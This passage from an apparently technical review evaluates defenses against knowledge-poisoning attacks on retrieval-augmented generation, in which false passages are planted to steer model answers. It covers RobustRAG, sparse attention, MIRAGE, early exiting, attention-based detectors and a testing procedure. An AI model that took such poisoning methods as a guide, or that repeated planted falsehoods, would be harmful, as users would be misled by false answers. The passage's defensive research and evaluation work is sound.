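| GPT-4o, Google | 61% → 60% | 56% → 60% | 5% → 1% |
| Mistral 7B, Wikipedia | 59% → 49% | 23% → 42% | 50% → 10% |
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 47% → 55% | 29% → 53% | 35% → 5% |

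The planted answer became rare in every row. But Mistral with Google passages gave fewer correct answers with the remedy than without it, even when one passage was false. Someone who saw only the last column would miss this drop and judge the remedy a success. With 100 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The method also needs a separate model call for each group, so ten passages in ten groups require about ten times as much computation.

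Any method that isolates passages has trouble with questions that require several of them. Choudhary and colleagues report that on HotpotQA, each passage on its own led to "I don't know". Yet with uncorrupted passages, Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA was 59% with RobustRAG and 51% without it. This is probably because RobustRAG discards the passages when no group of them produces an answer, and gives the model only the question. The good score would then come from the model's parametric knowledge, which could be checked by testing the model without passages.

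### Blocking attention between passages

A less drastic approach keeps all the passages in one prompt but stops them from affecting one another inside the model. Because each token's vector draws on earlier tokens, a false passage can alter how the model represents a genuine passage that follows it. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, prevented this by letting tokens in a passage draw only on the instructions and on earlier tokens in the same passage. The question and the answer could still draw on everything. The change requires no retraining, but the operator needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

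These are the results for Llama 8B on 1,000 Natural Questions.

| False passages | Correct, ordinary attention | Correct, sparse attention | Planted answer, ordinary | Planted answer, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 35% | 37% | 36% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 33% | 37% | 41% | 17% |
| 2 of 10 | 27% | 28% | 47% | 24% |
| 2 of 5 | 25% | 23% | 52% | 39% |
| 3 of 10 | 20% | 20% | 55% | 43% |

With one false passage out of five, the share of planted answers fell by 24 percentage points, but the share of correct answers rose by only four. The share of answers that contained neither the correct nor the planted value rose from about 26% to 46%. Dekel and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes replaced the planted answer with a different wrong one, taken from a genuine passage or from memory. The prompt didn't give the model the option to abstain, so many of the answers with neither value were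 probably false, and the overall rate of false answers may have hardly changed.

A larger model, Llama 3 70B, showed the same pattern. With one false passage out of ten, planted answers fell from 29% to 7%, and accuracy went from 47% to 46%.

The same study tested RAGDefender, a program that looks for suspicious similarities between passages and removes the suspicious ones before the model reads them. With five passages in the context, the system answered 28% of questions correctly when one was false and 35% when two were false. This kind of filter has more similarities to detect when several false passages resemble each other, so testing it without varying the number of false passages would be misleading.

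Dekel and colleagues tested how sparse attention affects accuracy on clean context by giving three models HotpotQA questions with only the genuine passages needed to answer them. Accuracy fell from 78% to 71% for Llama, from 78% to 75% for Qwen and from 79% to 73% for Mistral. After a short finetuning with sparse attention, the scores were 92%, 79% and 80%, respectively. The comparison doesn't include a model finetuned the same way with ordinary attention, so some of the improvement, especially Llama's, may come from training on the task.

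### Checking claims against one another

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, compare individual sentences from different passages before the model answers.

1. A program treats each sentence as a claim and pairs claims from different passages that share enough words.
2. An entailment model estimates whether the claims in each pair support or contradict each other. The program also searches for evidence against the highest-ranked claims.
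3. Each claim gets a score, mainly for how many other claims support it. The reputation of the website and the search rank count for less.
4. The program removes claims whose removal makes the remaining set more consistent.
5. If the remaining claims still contradict each other too often, or come from too few websites, the program discards them all and the model answers from memory. Otherwise the model receives the remaining claims instead of the passages.

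With *S* supporting pairs and *C* contradicting pairs left, the contradiction test in step 5 is essentially

$$\frac{C}{S+C}\le r_{\max}$$

The tests used 20 passages per question and four datasets of questions that call for long answers, so they don't cover SQuAD or Natural Questions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote passages to include factual errors or misleading framing. The scores below come from VeriScore, which automatically splits an answer into claims and checks each one. They are averages over the four datasets, and the RobustRAG averages are recalculated from the results for each dataset.

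| Model and method | Clean | Half of the passages false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary RAG | 85.3 | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | – | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MIRAGE | 87.6 | 83.4 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no passages | 75.9 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary RAG | 72.1 | 46.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, RobustRAG | – | 58.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, MIRAGE | 78.5 | 75.0 | 71.4 |
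| Qwen3-8B, no passages | 69.8 | 69.8 | 69.8 |

RobustRAG did worse than ordinary RAG with one model and better with the other. With both models, it did far worse than answering without passages. This is unsurprising because its guarantee requires useful passages to outnumber false ones, and half or all of the passages were false.

When all the passages were false, MIRAGE's good result came from answering closed-book, without using the passages. Step 5 accepted the claims for 87.2% of questions with clean passages, 48.6% with half of the passages false, and none with all of them false. The two-point lead over the no-passage baseline must therefore come from something else, possibly the fallback prompt, which tells the model to state its uncertainty and avoid speculation.

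The fallback works well here because the models could answer these questions fairly well without any passages. It would help less on questions they can't answer that way. The method also blocked 12.8% of questions with clean passages. This does little harm when the model can answer without the passages, but if the questions are about a company manual that wasn't in its training data, it probably couldn't answer any of the wrongly blocked questions.

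MIRAGE also relies on true claims agreeing with each other and false claims failing to agree. GPT-4o-mini introduced the errors passage by passage, so they were unlikely to agree. In practice, many websites may copy the same mistake, and Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that repeated misinformation can look trustworthy.

The number of websites mattered more than contradictions when every passage was false. Removing the website test lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 78.0 to 57.3, while removing the contradiction test lowered it only to 74.2. Anyone repeating this experiment should check that the falsified passages keep the web addresses of the originals. Otherwise, the program could detect the editing from the missing addresses instead of the false content.

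### Early exiting and what its guarantee covers

Before the model starts to answer, MIRAGE decides whether to use memory. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes this decision while the model is processing the prompt. It builds on an earlier finding that a model's accuracy with misleading context can peak at a middle layer and then fall in later ones. After each layer in the second half of the model, a program reads off the answer the model would give at that point. If the model's confidence reaches a threshold *λ*, the program stops there and uses that answer. If confidence never reaches the threshold, the system answers closed-book, without the context.

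To choose *λ*, they run the system on calibration questions with known answers and compare its error with the closed-book error:

$$\ell_c=\text{error with context}-\text{error without context}$$

When answers are scored right or wrong, this loss is 1 if the context turned a right answer wrong, −1 if it turned a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. A statistical procedure picks a threshold that keeps the expected loss on new questions below a chosen limit *ε*. If *ε* is 0.05, accuracy with context should be at most five percentage points below closed-book accuracy.

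This guarantee covers an average, so it allows serious damage on some of the questions. Suppose 500 questions have helpful passages and 500 have misleading ones, and the model can answer 300 in each group correctly without the passages. With the passages, it answers 450 of the first group and 150 of the second correctly. The average loss is zero, which is within the limit, but the model loses half of its correct answers in the second group. The guarantee also requires new questions and passages to resemble the calibration ones, which may stop being true once somebody starts falsifying documents.

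Wynn and colleagues tested the method on SQuAD 2.0 with T5-Large, an older Google model. They treated the unanswerable questions as the misleading ones, so the test doesn't cover falsified text. The system fell back on closed-book answers for 3.0% of the unanswerable questions and 0.9% of the answerable ones. The closed-book answer was better than the early answer in 71% of those unanswerable cases. The fallback was somewhat selective, but the system still relied on the model's reading of the paragraph for 97% of the unanswerable questions.

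Unlike most remedies, early exiting saves computation. On SQuAD 2.0, the method ran up to 81.8% fewer layers than with an older way of setting the threshold, which gave no credit for answers that the context improved.

### Showing the model its own answer

A model can fall back on its memory and still use the retrieved passages. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, asked each model for a closed-book answer, then put that draft into the prompt along with the passages. They used 1,500 questions, including 500 from Natural Questions, and between 5 and 100 ordinary Wikipedia passages, with no false ones planted among them.

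One of their measures is the no-degradation rate, the share of cases in which the answer with passages is at least as good as the closed-book answer. With right-or-wrong scoring, a case fails only if the model was right without passages and wrong with them. If *a* is closed-book accuracy and *o* is the parametric override rate, then

$$\text{no-degradation rate}=1-a\times o$$

A model with 70% closed-book accuracy that loses 20% of its known answers has a rate of 86%. A model with 30% closed-book accuracy that loses 40% of them has a rate of 88%. The second model loses a larger share of its known answers but scores better because it knew fewer to begin with. Cao and colleagues found that larger models could have lower rates than smaller ones, and they give the same reason. A tester who uses this measure should report *a* and *o* with it.

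All 11 models scored above 80% on this measure and on two others, which test whether adding or reordering passages makes answers worse. Still, on about 14% of the questions, Mistral Large answered correctly without passages but incorrectly with them. Adding the draft answer consistently raised the combined robustness score, but asking the model to select the relevant passages first did not.

However, the draft also seemed to limit the best accuracy models could reach with retrieval. A model can stick to its draft despite the passages, which helps when the draft is right and the passages are poor but hurts when the draft is wrong and the passages are good. Jeripity Venkata found that Claude followed a false sentence less often after committing to its own answer, which suggests that a draft would also offer some protection against planted falsehoods. That protection would come from the same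 resistance to the context, so a tester should also measure how often the model accepts a correct passage that contradicts its draft.

### Detecting a false passage from attention

When a model repeats a planted answer, it often pays far more attention to the passage that contains it than to the others. Choudhary and colleagues add up the attention that the answer's tokens give to each passage and convert the sums to percentages:

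$$s_i=100\times\frac{A_i}{\sum_j A_j}$$

If attention is spread evenly over ten passages, each scores 10% and the variance is zero. If one passage gets 40% and the other nine split the rest equally, the variance is 100. The program removes the highest-scoring passage when the variance exceeds a threshold. This threshold was 26.2 in the main tests and was set using clean passages from RealtimeQA.

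The detection rates below are the share of cases where the program removed the false passage, counting only those where ordinary RAG had given the planted answer. A false alarm is the removal of any passage from a fully clean context.

| Questions | Detected, Mistral 7B | False alarms, Mistral 7B | Detected, Llama 2 7B | False alarms, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 95% | 11% | 77% | 9% |
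| RealtimeQA | 92% | 26% | 79% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 71% | 36% | 70% | 36% |

Across all settings, the average detection rate was 86% and the average false-alarm rate was 24%. Natural Questions had the lowest detection rate and the highest false-alarm rate of the three sets, possibly because fewer of its passages contain the answer. If only one genuine passage contains the answer, the model will concentrate on it, and the program may remove the only good evidence. The method therefore assumes that at least two genuine passages support the right answer and that false passages are a minority.

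These rates make the program a poor alarm when false passages are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions have a false passage that would change the answer. At the Natural Questions rates, the program would catch about 70 of them and raise 3,564 false alarms, so only 2% of its alarms would be correct. It is more useful for silently filtering out passages, because losing one of ten clean passages often does no harm. With filtering, clean accuracy on Natural Questions fell by about two to five points, depending on the model.

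Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, measure the same concentration with entropy. If *w*ᵢ is a passage's share of the attention, adjusted for its length, then

$$H=-\sum_i w_i\log w_i$$

Five passages with equal shares give an entropy of 1.61. If one passage has 80% and the others 5% each, the entropy is 0.78. Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this and related measures, using Llama 3.1 8B and contexts in which two of five passages were false. With ten answers per question, its AUC was 0.83 on HotpotQA and, on two similar datasets, 0.93 (2Wiki) and 0.91 (MuSiQue). The AUCs were between 0.80 and 0.88 when the classifier used a single answer per question.

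The trained classifier's F1 scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.86, but no separate false-alarm rates were reported. Half of the test cases were corrupted, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67. Llama 3.1 8B, when asked to spot the corrupted contexts, had an F1 of 0.68 and an AUC barely above chance, so it was probably flagging nearly everything. If the trained classifier's misses and false alarms were equally common, its F1 of 0.78 on HotpotQA would mean that it wrongly flagged 22% of the uncorrupted contexts.

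Neither study establishes that a passage attracts more attention because it is false. The planted passages were written to answer the question directly, and a true passage written in the same way might attract just as much attention. A good control would replace the same number of passages with true ones generated by the same language model, like the guiding passages that Su and colleagues used. If the detector flags those too, it is detecting direct answers rather than falsehood.

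### Training on corrupted text

Garg and Beck finetuned their ten-layer number-sequence model on damaged sequences. Before finetuning, the model could tolerate 40% corruption, meaning its accuracy was still at least 50% at that rate.

| Corruption in the finetuning data | Clean accuracy | Effect on tolerated corruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 40% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 90% |
| 70% | 92.2% | smaller gain |
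| 90% | 60.0% | weaker gain |

Training on half-damaged sequences more than doubled the corruption the model could tolerate, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean sequences. Heavier damage in training did lower that accuracy. Despite the 90% figure, the model gets up to half of such sequences wrong.

Garg and Beck also finetuned Llama 3 8B on corrupted questions, including some from SQuAD. Accuracy under corruption generally improved, most clearly on SQuAD and for deleted words, replaced words and scrambled spelling. No single amount of corruption in the training data was best for every kind of damage, and they report the gains only in graphs. Because the passages still contained the correct answer, the results support finetuning as a remedy for garbled text but provide little evidence about whether it helps with false text.

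For falsehoods, the training examples also have to teach the model either to follow an altered passage or to resist it and give the original answer. Goyal and colleagues taught models to follow the passage, which lowered ordinary SQuAD accuracy in one setting. A model can also learn shortcuts from the training examples, as Jia and Liang's retrained system did, so a test after finetuning should use kinds of damage, false names and placements of the damage that the training data didn't contain.

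### When a lower hallucination rate is only more abstention

Suppose a system gives 60 correct answers, 30 false answers and 10 abstentions on 100 questions with corrupted passages. The table compares three hypothetical remedies. Remedy A replaces a random third of the answers with "Not enough information". Remedy B abstains when it detects a conflict. Remedy C helps the model find the right answer.

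| | Correct | False | Abstained | False, of all questions | False, of committed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 33% |
| Remedy A | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 33% |
| Remedy B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 15% | 21% |
| Remedy C | 72 | 18 | 10 | 18% | 20% |

Remedy A cuts the hallucination rate by a third without detecting anything. This is clear from the hallucination rate among committed answers, which doesn't change. Another useful measure is the number of correct answers lost for each false answer removed. Remedy A loses 20 correct answers to remove 10 false ones, the same two-to-one ratio of correct to false answers as at the start. Remedy B loses only 5 correct answers to remove 15 false ones. Any remedy that abstains more should beat random abstention at the same abstention rate.

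Whether B or C is better depends on how much harm a false answer would do. C leaves three more false answers than B but gives 17 more correct ones, so it would suit a trivia app, while B might suit a pharmacy.

### Weighing the gain against the clean cost

Most questions in a working system will have clean passages, so a small loss on those can outweigh a large gain on the rest. If a remedy lowers clean accuracy by *c* points and raises accuracy under corruption by *g* points, it increases the total number of correct answers only when the share of corrupted questions exceeds

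$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

For RobustRAG with Mistral and Wikipedia passages, *c* is 10 and *g* is 19, so more than 34% of questions would need a false passage before the remedy did more good than harm. For Llama 3.1 8B with Google passages, *c* is 2 and *g* is 17, so the threshold is about 11%. An operator who considers one planted answer worse than several missing ones can accept a lower threshold, but should state that weighting.

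### Procedure for testing a remedy

1. Save the retrieved passages, and run the system with and without the remedy on the same questions at the same applied doses. If the remedy acts on the search itself, save the corrupted collection instead.
2. Include zero, one and several false passages. RAGDefender's results show that a remedy can do better with two false passages than with one.
3. Include a case where false passages outnumber the genuine ones that support the right answer, and another where every passage is false. Compare both with closed-book accuracy. A remedy that does worse than no passages at all should have discarded them.
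4. Include a case where the minority is right, such as one new refund policy among four copies of the old one. Methods that rely on agreement may reject the correction.
5. Print the same four answer counts as in any corruption test, with and without the remedy. A lower attack success rate can hide a rise in other false answers, as it may have done with sparse attention.
6. Report clean accuracy and clean abstention with and without the remedy, and the share of clean contexts that it filters or blocks.
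7. Switch off the remedy's parts one at a time. If it has a memory fallback, also run the fallback prompt alone on every question.
8. Set all thresholds on questions that don't appear in the test, and try at least one dataset that played no part in setting them.
9. Report the number of model calls and the added delay per question.
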